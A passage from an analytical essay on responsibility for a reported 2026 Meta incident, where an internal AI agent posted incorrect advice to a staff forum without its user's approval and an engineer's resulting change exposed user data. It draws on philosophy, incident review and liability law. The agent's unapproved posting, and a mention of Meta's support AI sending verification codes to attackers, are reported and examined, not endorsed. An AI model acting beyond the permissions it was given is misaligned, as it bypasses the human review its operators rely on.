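- the owners of the access controls, meaning whoever maintained the rules that should have kept the data closed and the tools for changing them
- the managers who set the terms on which staff could use agents
- the agent itself

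Meta hasn't identified any of these people, and one team may have filled more than one of the roles.

### Every link was a cause

The usual first test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without a particular act or omission. By this test, almost everyone involved in the March incident was a cause of it.

In simplified form, the incident began with a forum question and ended with a change that gave unauthorized staff access to data. The agent would not have produced an answer without the invoking engineer's request. A correct answer would have done no harm, and a wrong one shown only to the invoking engineer would probably not have reached anyone else. The data would not have been exposed if the acting engineer had ignored the advice or the access controls had blocked the change. Even the original question was a but-for cause of the exposure, though nobody thinks it was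 wrong to ask it.

The real incident was probably more complicated, and the additional issues in Meta's internal report may be further links in the chain. The builders and managers are in the chain mainly because of things they didn't do, so applying the test to them means guessing what would have happened if they had done those things. For example, an approval step would have broken the chain only if the engineer who invoked the agent had rejected the draft.

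Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure how much an outcome depends on each of its causes. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this cause became decisive. Anything that wasn't a cause has a degree of 0. Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six who voted for the winner could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each of them has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one more vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

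In the March chain, k is 0 for every link, so every link scores 1. Each failure would score 1 whether the chain had two failures or twenty, because the scores are not shares of a fixed total.

The agent's score would be lower if a colleague had posted the same advice on the thread, and the acting engineer had read both answers and would have followed either. Removing one answer would then make no difference unless the other were removed too, so k would be 1 and each answer would score 1/2. The engineer's decision would still score 1. If the colleague had replied after the engineer made the change, the colleague's answer would score 0 because it came too late to cause anything. The agent's score doesn't fall merely because a colleague could have posted the same advice, so Clayton's remark that a human could have made the same mistake doesn't change the agent's causal role.

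In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Thompson (2017) considered a stronger excuse, common in large organizations: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excuse works for one person, it also works for everyone who would have taken their place, so nobody is responsible. Thompson concluded that an act can count as a cause even when somebody else would have brought about the same result.

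Causation alone is not enough to single out the engineer who acted. Clayton was right that better checks by this engineer would have avoided the incident, but so would better checks by whoever maintained the access controls.

People still pick out one cause from many. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that ideas about what is normal influence which one they choose. Thompson similarly argues that calling something "the cause" involves a judgment about whether people behaved as we expect them to, or as their duties require. In March most reporters treated the agent's unapproved post as the abnormal event, while Clayton emphasized the engineer's missing checks. But engineers at Meta get technical answers from a forum every day, so following a forum answer may have been the most ordinary part of the incident.

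### What people knew, and what they should have known

Chockler and Halpern separately define a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed before they acted. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the loaded one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

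In another example, closer to Meta's case, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous for such patients, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. Based on what the doctor would then have known, the degree of blame is high.

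Clayton's phrase "known better, or did other checks" raises the same issue. If the acting engineer thought there was a 5% chance that the change would open data to the wrong people, the engineer's degree of blame, judged by that belief, would be 0.05. If the engineer should have checked the settings, and a quick look would have shown exactly who was about to gain access, the degree of blame would be close to 1. Clayton assumed that the engineer should be judged by what a check would have shown, but didn't establish that such a check was possible.

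The same method assigns more blame to the owners of the access controls, because they are responsible for many changes at once. To use invented numbers, suppose engineers make 1,000 changes a year that touch access rules, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of exposing something sensitive. An engineer making one change sees a risk of 0.2%. The owners, looking at the whole year, should see a probability of about 86% that at least one change will expose something. If they could install a check that would stop every such exposure and decide not to, their degree of blame for having some exposure that year is about 0.86. Thompson writes that executives are at fault if they should have known that a certain kind of mistake was probable, even if they didn't foresee a subordinate's specific mistake.

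Chockler and Halpern warn that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, both of which matter morally. A high degree of blame in their sense is a reason to ask what else a person could have done and what the drawbacks would have been.

### Knowledge, control and prevention

The table compares the six candidates on what they could know, what they could control and how easily they could prevent a repeat. The comparison is based on their roles because the facts about the individuals are not public.

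| | Could know | Could control | Could prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting engineer | That a bot wrote the answer; perhaps not who would gain access | Whether to make this change | Cheaply once, but only by checking every future change |
| Invoking engineer | That the agent makes mistakes; perhaps not that it might post | The request, and possibly some settings | Hardly at all, except by using the agent less |
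| Agent's builders | That it would sometimes be wrong, and that it could post | Approval steps, defaults and labels | Fairly cheaply, at some cost in users' time |
| Access-control owners | That some changes would be mistaken, whoever suggested them | Who may widen access, and after what checks | With one automatic test that covers everyone |
| Managers | How much they were encouraging staff to use AI | Where agents may post, and what staff must check | Cheaply on paper, though people can ignore a rule |
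| The agent | Only what its model and its inputs provide | Its output, within the tools it has | Only if people change it |

The engineer who made the change had the most direct control over it and, as far as anyone knows, the last human chance to stop it. That is a good reason to assign the engineer some blame, but the owners of the access controls are better placed to prevent the next exposure, because they could build a single test to catch it.

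The engineer who invoked the agent is the least responsible. Meta was encouraging its staff to use AI in this way, and an engineer who didn't know that the agent could post had no reason to guard against it. The engineer would be more responsible if they had switched on automatic posting, or had seen the reply on the thread and left it there without reading it. The reports don't give the time between the post and the change, so it's unclear whether the engineer had a chance to take the reply down.

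If anyone decided whether the agent needed consent to post on the forum, it was the people who built it. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that an organization has to build accountability into a deployment before the agent acts, and that a system that can only read may need very little. Meta's agent could publish to colleagues but apparently couldn't change the systems that held the data, so a modest safeguard, such as showing the draft to the engineer who invoked the agent, would have suited that level of risk.

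A later exposure at Meta is another reason to examine the access controls closely. According to an internal security notice described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, employee data in 45,000 tables had been exposed. The data came from a program that began tracking workers' corporate laptops in April, and it included private conversations and performance information. The two incidents may have had different causes, but if Meta's systems let the wrong employees reach sensitive data again after March, improving the agent's answers would have solved only part of the problem.

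The agent's wrong answer was as much a cause as anything else in the chain. But the agent can't be accountable in the ordinary sense, because it can't compensate anyone and can't change its own permissions unless somebody has allowed it to. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), from the Blog of the APA, reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the warning that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision.

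*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) offers a way to study an agent's error without blaming the agent. It distinguishes cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding information, from system factors (design and development choices) and contextual factors (such as the tools available to the agent). Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of an incident, but they arise from system and contextual factors. The agent's bad advice in March was a cognitive error. Investigators using this framework would then ask how Meta had trained and instructed the agent, what information the agent had about the system in question, and why it could post.

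*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) goes further and assigns responsibility entirely to the humans who configure an agent's operating limits. It also recommends that investigators rely on records captured by the surrounding systems and disregard the agent's explanations of its own behavior. That recommendation is sensible, because an agent can give a plausible account of why it posted that has little to do with the real reason. But assigning all responsibility to the people who configured the agent is too strong for this case, because it would completely clear the engineer who acted, even though they did not make that engineer's decision.

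### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing through the reactor, when it was losing water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. A Los Angeles Times headline two weeks later blamed the accident primarily on "human error".

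Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's speed, the autopilot stopped working, and the pilots mishandled the stall that followed. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encouraged this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take over, and certification doesn't cover how well pilots and software work together. An autopilot that meets this standard is not considered to have failed, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

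Clayton's account of the March incident has a similar structure. The agent answered a question, as it was meant to, and a footer identified it as a bot. If the tool had to do no more than that, the error could only have been the engineer's.

One can object that the acting engineer had full control over the decision and so doesn't fit the definition of a crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, and the Air France pilots had less than five minutes to respond and a cockpit full of alarms. Nobody has reported any emergency at Meta, and the engineer could have left the system alone.

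But the engineer controlled the change, which is different from controlling its effects. Elish accepts that the operators' actions led to the Three Mile Island accident and made it worse, but she objects to looking at those actions in isolation from the control room and the management. For Meta, the relevant fact is what the engineer could see when making the change. The term "crumple zone" fits quite well if the screen didn't show who was about to gain access, but it is an excuse if the screen listed everyone and the engineer clicked past the list.

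The public reaction in March differed from Elish's main cases. Most headlines blamed the machine, while Meta pointed to a person. Elish expects crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicized accident, before investigators have done their work. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. Clayton spoke within days of the first story, but The Information had already seen an internal incident report, so Meta knew much more about the causes than the public did.

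Recent writers describe two ways responsibility can be misdirected. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that keeping a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users and contractors while the companies that provide AI disclaim the harm it does. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* raises the opposite concern, that rules written as though agents understood and decided things direct accountability toward a subject that doesn't exist. The researcher Kate Crawford calls a version of this "accountability laundering", in which companies blame the algorithm. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reported her using the phrase after Summer Yue's inbox incident, two weeks before the March exposure became public. Clayton did not do this, and defended the agent instead of blaming it.

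### The responsibility gap

If the people involved had too little control to deserve blame, perhaps nobody deserves it. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines would make this common.

Matthias starts from the view that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently. With ordinary machines, the operating instructions divide responsibility. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. This division no longer works when a machine learns while in use. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adapts to traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings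 since leaving the factory, and nobody in the building had told it to do so. Matthias concludes that blaming either the manufacturer or the people in the building would be unjust, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

Part of this applies to Meta's agent, whose builders didn't write its answers and couldn't have predicted this one. But Matthias was concerned with situations in which human supervision is impossible or too expensive. In his example of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, he rejects having a doctor check each result because the machine is meant for places that have no such doctor. At Meta, the software engineer who had just asked for the analysis could have read it before it went out. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* objects more generally that autonomous systems don't necessarily lead to a responsibility gap and that a gap isn't necessarily a problem.

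A defender of Matthias could reply that one engineer can easily read one draft, but that agents are worth having only if people don't need to read everything they write. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) quotes practitioners on how hard it is for companies to keep humans overseeing every agent and every decision. Oversight at that scale is hard, but a company that finds it too difficult and goes without it has still made a decision that people can be held responsible for. Matthias doubted that statistics could help here, since knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. He may be right about blame for a single bad answer, but the error rate is one of the main things a responsible person would want to know before letting a tool publish answers unread.

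Matthias conceded in a footnote that a manufacturer might be at fault for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. The Irish Times (2023) later reported his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

Responsibility would be harder to assign if an agent had no identifiable owner. For such cases, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable. That isn't necessary here, because Meta ran the agent on its own forum for its own staff.

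### Many hands, and the case for individual responsibility

Agreeing that Meta was responsible is easier than determining who at Meta was. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, which makes it hard to assign moral responsibility to any of them. Blaming individuals can be unfair to people who couldn't have prevented the outcome, but blaming only the organization treats the members who did the most harm the same as everyone else.

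In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility is missing "in principle", mainly because of the methods those philosophers use. They disagree with Thompson less than it seems, because his own solution was to look harder for individuals. In Meta's case, most of the difficulty is practical. The company could probably work out who decided to let the agent post and who allowed a single change to expose so much data, but outsiders can't because Meta hasn't released its report.

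There is a good case for holding individuals responsible, because if "the system" is always at fault, careful engineers get no credit and careless ones have less reason to change. Thompson recommends being as precise about what people are responsible for as about who they are. On the published facts, the acting engineer is responsible for changing a sensitive system without finding out enough about what the change would do. That is a fault if the engineer had a practical way to find out, even though other people made mistakes too. But it is much less than responsibility for the whole exposure, including how much data became accessible and for how long.

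*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that people instinctively look for a human scapegoat when an artificial system can't answer for its intentions, and that a chain of responsibility among many agents may have no single end. The acting engineer would be a scapegoat if the inquiry stopped with them. It should also cover more senior people, because the same standard applies to them. Thompson argues that when staff have strong incentives to finish a job quickly, executives should expect some of them to compromise on safety. Meta's managers had tied rewards to the use of AI, so they had reason to expect that some engineers would rely on it too much.

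Thompson also argues for giving named people responsibility for an organization's design before anything goes wrong. They would look for structural weaknesses and recommend changes, and if they neglected this, everyone would know whom to blame. He wants them to be knowledgeable and independent. Before the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, for example, one US agency both promoted and regulated offshore drilling, and the government later split it up. A company could have a similar conflict if the managers who must increase the use of AI also decide what agents may do without approval. Nobody has reported whether Meta divided those jobs.

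This solution adds more people, as Thompson admits, and somebody has to watch the new overseers as well. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that people tend to treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, but agents don't reliably behave as if they answered to that owner. When agents set off one another's behavior, responsibility spreads among owners, users and designers. Meta's case was fairly simple because it involved one agent and one forum post. The company could assign each agent an owner with the power to switch it off, and each sensitive dataset a separate owner. The system would then require the dataset owner's consent before anyone widened access.

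### Blameless review at Meta

Facebook had an incident review process long before it had AI agents. Maurer, then a technical lead at the company, wrote in 2015 that the goal of incident review was "not to assign blame" and that nobody had lost their job because an incident they caused was reviewed. In 2024, hamy.xyz described the reviews as blameless and called companies that put blame first ineffective, because their employees can't take the risks needed to solve problems.

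Maurer had evidence that people were involved in many failures, because the site was more reliable when its engineers weren't changing it. Incidents were much less common at weekends, although traffic stayed about the same. In one six-month period, the only two weeks without an incident were Christmas week and the week when employees were supposed to be writing peer reviews. He took this pattern to mean that Facebook's infrastructure could already recover from most failures that people hadn't caused, not that its engineers were careless. His remedy was to build systems that caught bad changes.

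His review method has four steps: detection, escalation, remediation and prevention. Reviewers first ask how people found the problem, for example through an alarm or a user's report. They then ask whether the right people became involved quickly enough, what those people did to fix the problem, and whether software could do it next time. Finally, they look for ways to remove the risk or limit the damage from a similar incident.

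For the March exposure, the first three steps concern the two hours when the data was open. If Meta took 110 minutes to notice the exposure and 10 minutes to close the access, the main weakness was in monitoring. Facebook had a tool that matched software errors with recent changes to settings, but a rule that lets in too many people may produce no error. If an alarm went off after 10 minutes and Meta then took 110 minutes to find someone who could reverse the change, the weakness was in escalation or remediation. In either case, the engineer who acted was not the main cause of the exposure's length.

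Preventing another incident requires looking at everyone's part in this one, including the engineer's. "Check more carefully" is a possible lesson, but a weak one because it changes nothing in the system. A reviewer who followed Maurer's advice to look for ways to fail gracefully might propose that a change to an access rule apply only to the engineer who makes it until the data's owner agrees to extend it to other people. With that safeguard, the same wrong advice would have exposed much less data.

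Thompson would see a danger in reviews that avoid blame. He criticizes the 9/11 Commission for declining to judge individuals. The commission wrote that "information was not shared", which didn't show whose job needed to change. He doesn't insist on publishing names, but he thinks investigators must know who made which decisions to separate personal mistakes from structural ones. Meta's process seems to allow for this, since reviewers trace the root cause down to the relevant code, according to hamy.xyz. They can record that one engineer changed a rule without a second opinion and still spend most of their time on why the system allowed it.

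Clayton's statement didn't strictly violate this practice. It was a press statement, not an incident review, Clayton didn't name the engineer, and any explanation of an incident will mention what the people involved did. Clayton was also answering reporters who were asking about a rogue agent, so some emphasis on the human role was natural.

Clayton's statement does work against the purpose of the practice. Clayton singled out one cause, saying the incident would have been avoided if the engineer who acted had known more or done more checks, and mentioned no improvement that Meta itself could make. Colleagues could probably identify the engineer from the thread. Meta wants its staff to report problems early and often, and engineers may hesitate to do so if they think a spokesperson will later tell the press that they should have known better. Following Maurer's approach more closely, Clayton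 could have said just as briefly that an employee followed incorrect advice, that Meta's systems should have caught the change, and that Meta was fixing that. Meta may have had legal or commercial reasons not to say this.

No outlet has reported that Meta disciplined either engineer. If the practice Maurer described still holds, neither would have been fired as a result of the review itself.

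## What the law demands of the company

If the March exposure had harmed a user, the user could have sued Meta, so a court would probably not have had to decide which person at the company deserved the most blame. No such harm is known, so the question of who would have paid is hypothetical. Whether Meta had to tell anyone about the incident is a separate question.

### Why the company pays

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong itself. If a courier carelessly hits a cyclist while making deliveries, the courier's employer pays, but usually not if the courier had borrowed the van for a weekend trip. The usual justification is that a business that profits from people's work should also pay for their predictable mistakes.

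An engineer who changes a company system to solve a technical problem is doing their job. A harmed user would have had to show that somebody at Meta was careless, so Clayton's remark about the acting engineer's missing checks would have helped the user rather than Meta.

The case would be harder if an engineer had used the open access to read an ex-partner's messages. A court might decide that this fell outside the engineer's job. The user could then argue that Meta itself was careless in leaving the data open. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property.

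Vicarious liability doesn't extend to the AI agent, because in law an agent is a person who acts on somebody else's behalf. Software can't own money, owe a duty or be sued. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court would therefore ask whether Meta took reasonable care in building, configuring and supervising the tool.

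An employer is automatically liable when a careless employee causes harm, but when a tool gives a wrong answer, the victim generally has to show that a person was careless with it. The engineer's part in the March incident would therefore have made a lawsuit against Meta easier to win.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for the information its AI gives people involves the chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. According to the answer, customers who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words"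 but did not pay the refund.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt on a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

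Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

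Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Clayton's point about "other checks" is similar but stronger, because Meta can expect more of an engineer with power over its systems than an airline can expect of a grieving customer.

The ruling would have changed little for a harmed Meta user. As Business Law Today acknowledges, it isn't a court decision, and it doesn't bind judges in California. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. An employee represented it, and it supplied neither information about how the chatbot worked nor the contract terms it relied on. The user's claim would also have differed, because Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, while a Meta user would never have seen the agent's. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada*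 (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, which seems about right. The ruling is mainly useful as an example of how badly the separate-entity argument can fail, and Meta has not made that argument about the March incident.

### California's AB 316

California has since ruled out a similar argument by statute. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025, after a 78–0 vote in the Assembly. It took effect on 1 January 2026, about ten weeks before the incident.

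The law added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code. It bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still dispute causation or foreseeability, raise other defenses, and present evidence that somebody else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case, so companies aren't automatically liable.

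If a user had sued over the March exposure, Meta would have come under the law both as the developer of the agent and as its user. It could not have escaped liability by arguing that the agent had posted the answer on its own initiative. Clayton's arguments would have remained available, but they would have been much less useful in court than in the press:

- Meta could have argued that the acting engineer's decision caused the exposure and the agent's post did not. But Meta would also have been liable for the engineer's carelessness.
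- It could have argued that a human might have given the same advice. But if a human employee had given it carelessly, Meta would have been liable for that too.
- It could have argued that nobody could foresee this particular error. But the footer that Clayton cited would have suggested that Meta expected people to need a warning about the bot's answers.

Evidence of fault would matter more if it pointed to a person or company independent of Meta. Nobody has reported which language model the agent used. If another company supplied it, Meta could have tried to shift some of the cost to that supplier. The supplier might have replied that Meta had decided where the agent could post.

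A user whose data was accessible to employees but never opened would have struggled to show harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered credit files that wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists. It held that thousands of those people could not seek damages in federal court because TransUnion had not sent their files to any business. In a footnote, the Court noted that many American courts had not traditionally treated disclosure within a company as publication in defamation cases. State courts have their own rules about who can sue, but this is a serious obstacle for anyone complaining about an exposure limited to Meta's staff.

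### The SAFE AI Act draft

Congress is considering broader liability for AI developers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require companies that build the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. States could adopt stronger protections. Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the draft text on 2 December. The sponsors have published the text as a discussion draft for comment, and it has no legal force.

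According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If that means liability without proof of carelessness, a harmed user would no longer have to prove one of the hardest parts of their case. Lawyers could still argue about whether the agent in the March incident acted "against" a user. Posting the answer was an unintended action, but the agent posted it to colleagues, and the data was exposed only after an engineer made a change.

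The liability would also fall on the model's developer. If Meta had built its agent on another company's model, such a rule might make that company pay for harm caused by a tool that Meta had configured and given access to its own forum. Meta could still be liable under ordinary negligence law.

Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft bill's measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt dangerous models almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until mid-2028. Only one of its three sponsors is a Republican.

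*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a separate, narrower proposal, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when their agents cause harm. Both proposals concern people outside the company, and nobody outside Meta is known to have been harmed in March.

### Whether Meta had to report the incident

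California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
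- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law also counts serious injuries toward the 50.

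The March incident meets none of these definitions, even if Meta counts as a covered developer and its agent ran on a covered model. The last one doesn't apply, although many headlines called the agent "rogue", because posting without approval isn't deception and none of the early reports suggests that the agent hid anything from Meta. A report under SB 53 would not have informed the public directly, because the law exempts these reports from public-records requests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations only on model developers. A company that runs an agent on somebody else's model does not have to report incidents under either law.

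The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU legal obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the protection of personal data. The word "indirectly" could cover cases where a person acts on an AI's advice. If the March exposure involved European users' data and broke EU data protection law, it could arguably have been a serious incident.

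Article 73, however, requires reports only from providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market. High-risk systems include certain ones used in hiring, credit scoring and border control. Meta's tool analyzed technical questions for engineers, and nothing published about it suggests that it counts as high-risk.

Article 73 also didn't apply yet in March. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but a later amendment postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the later one being for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. (This amendment is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR's breach rules.)

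Another article of the Act, Article 55, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that it has "key limitations". The paper urges regulators to interpret the rules according to their purpose, so that cases like a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face don't go unreported. That reading might bring more incidents within Article 55, but it would be hard to justify including a wrong answer on an internal forum, particularly when nobody knows which model wrote it.

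So neither SB 53 nor Article 73 would have required Meta to report the incident, but the GDPR may have required a confidential notification if the exposure involved European users. California's breach law (Civil Code section 1798.82) requires companies to tell residents when an unauthorized person has acquired certain personal information. It exempts employees who acquire data in good faith for their employer's purposes, provided nobody misuses the data or discloses it further. Meta probably had no duty to tell users in California if engineers merely had access to data or came across it while working, but the exemption would not apply if one of them deliberately copied records for personal use.

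None of these rules would have required Meta to explain publicly how its agent came to post the answer or why one engineer's change exposed so much data. The public learned of the incident because The Information had seen internal documents.

### What the incident databases can add

Two public databases recorded the incident. The AI Incident Database lists it as number 1471. In a June 2026 copy, the entry relied on one news report, from The Verge. Its editor worded the description carefully, using "reportedly", "allegedly" and "purportedly" within two sentences. But the entry names Meta's users among the parties allegedly harmed, which goes further than The Verge's report that employees had unauthorized access to user data. The Verge did not report that any user had suffered as a result.

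The database's software also suggests similar incidents by comparing text. For incident 1471, which involved a forum post and an access rule, it suggested Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, an Uber car that killed a pedestrian, and a collection of Tesla Autopilot crashes. These have almost nothing to do with it. The site asks readers to flag unrelated suggestions.

The OECD monitor distinguishes incidents, in which harm has occurred, from hazards, in which it could occur. Its AI-written entry classed the March case as an incident because the exposure was "a direct harm to privacy and security". That is defensible, but the entry treats harm as established when it depends partly on whether anyone opened the data. The entry's explanation also cites AI agents attacking company systems and stealing data, but those details come from other cases in the article it was summarizing. They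 make the classification of Meta's case look better supported than it is.

Databases like these give incidents a permanent record that people can find after news coverage ends, and researchers can use them to look for patterns across companies. But a database that relies on press reports can't establish what happened inside Meta. A researcher who counted incidents would also miss those that no employee leaked, and the count for each company would depend partly on how many reporters were covering it.

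The AI Incident Database has a button for responding to an incident, which Meta could use to correct the date or dispute the claim that users suffered harm. The entry would be much more useful if Meta added a link to its own account of the incident.

### How Meta has explained other failures

Meta has published such an account before. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours. The next day Santosh Janardhan, then the company's vice president of infrastructure, published *More details about the October 4 outage*. He explained that during routine maintenance, engineers had issued a command to check the capacity of the network connecting Facebook's data centers. The command disconnected all the data centers. An audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug.

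Janardhan also explained why the repair took so long. When the data centers became unreachable, Facebook's servers stopped announcing the routes to the machines that translate web addresses into network locations, so the rest of the internet couldn't find the company's sites. The same failure disabled many of the internal tools engineers would normally have used to investigate. The company had to send people to the data centers, where strict physical security slowed them down. Engineers then restored services gradually to avoid a surge in traffic and power use.

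In both the 2021 outage and the March incident, somebody at the company made a change with much larger effects than intended, and no safeguard stopped it. In 2021 Janardhan identified the safeguard that had failed and didn't suggest that the engineers should have known better, whereas in March Clayton mentioned checks the engineer hadn't made but no failed safeguard. The company's first statement about the 2021 outage also said there was "no evidence that user data was compromised", which was easier to believe because the cause it described had nothing to do with access to data.

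The Instagram account takeovers of May 2026 are a less flattering comparison for Meta. Its support AI sent verification codes to attackers, and Orosz noted in June that Meta had not published a postmortem.

The account holders were outsiders who lost control of their accounts. If they sued in California, AB 316 would prevent Meta from arguing that the support AI had sent the codes autonomously, although Meta could still argue that the attackers were at fault. A court might also question whether the tool was separate from the company's service, as Rivers did with Air Canada's chatbot. These users had a stronger claim to an explanation than anyone affected by the March exposure, yet Meta had told the public less than it did after the outage.

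Three incidents are too few to show a policy, but the difference has plausible explanations. Everyone could see that Facebook was down in 2021, and users and advertisers wanted to know why. Hardly anyone outside Meta could have noticed the March exposure. A detailed account of a security failure may also help attackers, particularly before the company has fixed it.

### What a fuller account would contain

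Janardhan's post covered the change that caused the outage, the safeguard that failed, the reasons for the delay and how engineers restored service. An equivalent account of the March incident would also need to cover the agent and the data:

- the original question, the agent's answer and the change the engineer made, with sensitive details removed
- whether the tool had an approval step for forum posts, and why the reply appeared without the invoking engineer's consent
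- the footer's wording, and whether the acting engineer replied to the bot before or after making the change
- the times when the access opened, when Meta noticed and when it closed the access
- the kinds of data involved, the number of users affected and the number of employees who could reach their data
- what the access logs recorded, and whether anyone opened or copied anything
- the "additional issues" in the internal report
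- the reviews or automatic checks that the change passed through, and what Meta has altered since
- any regulators that Meta notified

Meta could publish most of this without naming either engineer. It might reasonably withhold the names of internal systems or the exact access rule, since those could help someone trying to break in. But the footer's wording and how long it took anyone to notice probably wouldn't help an attacker.

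Meta's lawyers might worry that a frank account would help plaintiffs, and under AB 316 a company can't defend itself by blaming the AI alone. That worry is a weaker reason for not announcing a fix, because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, although this protection may not cover the company's own analysis of what went wrong. Amazon announced mandatory peer review after the Kiro interruption while still maintaining that user error was the cause.
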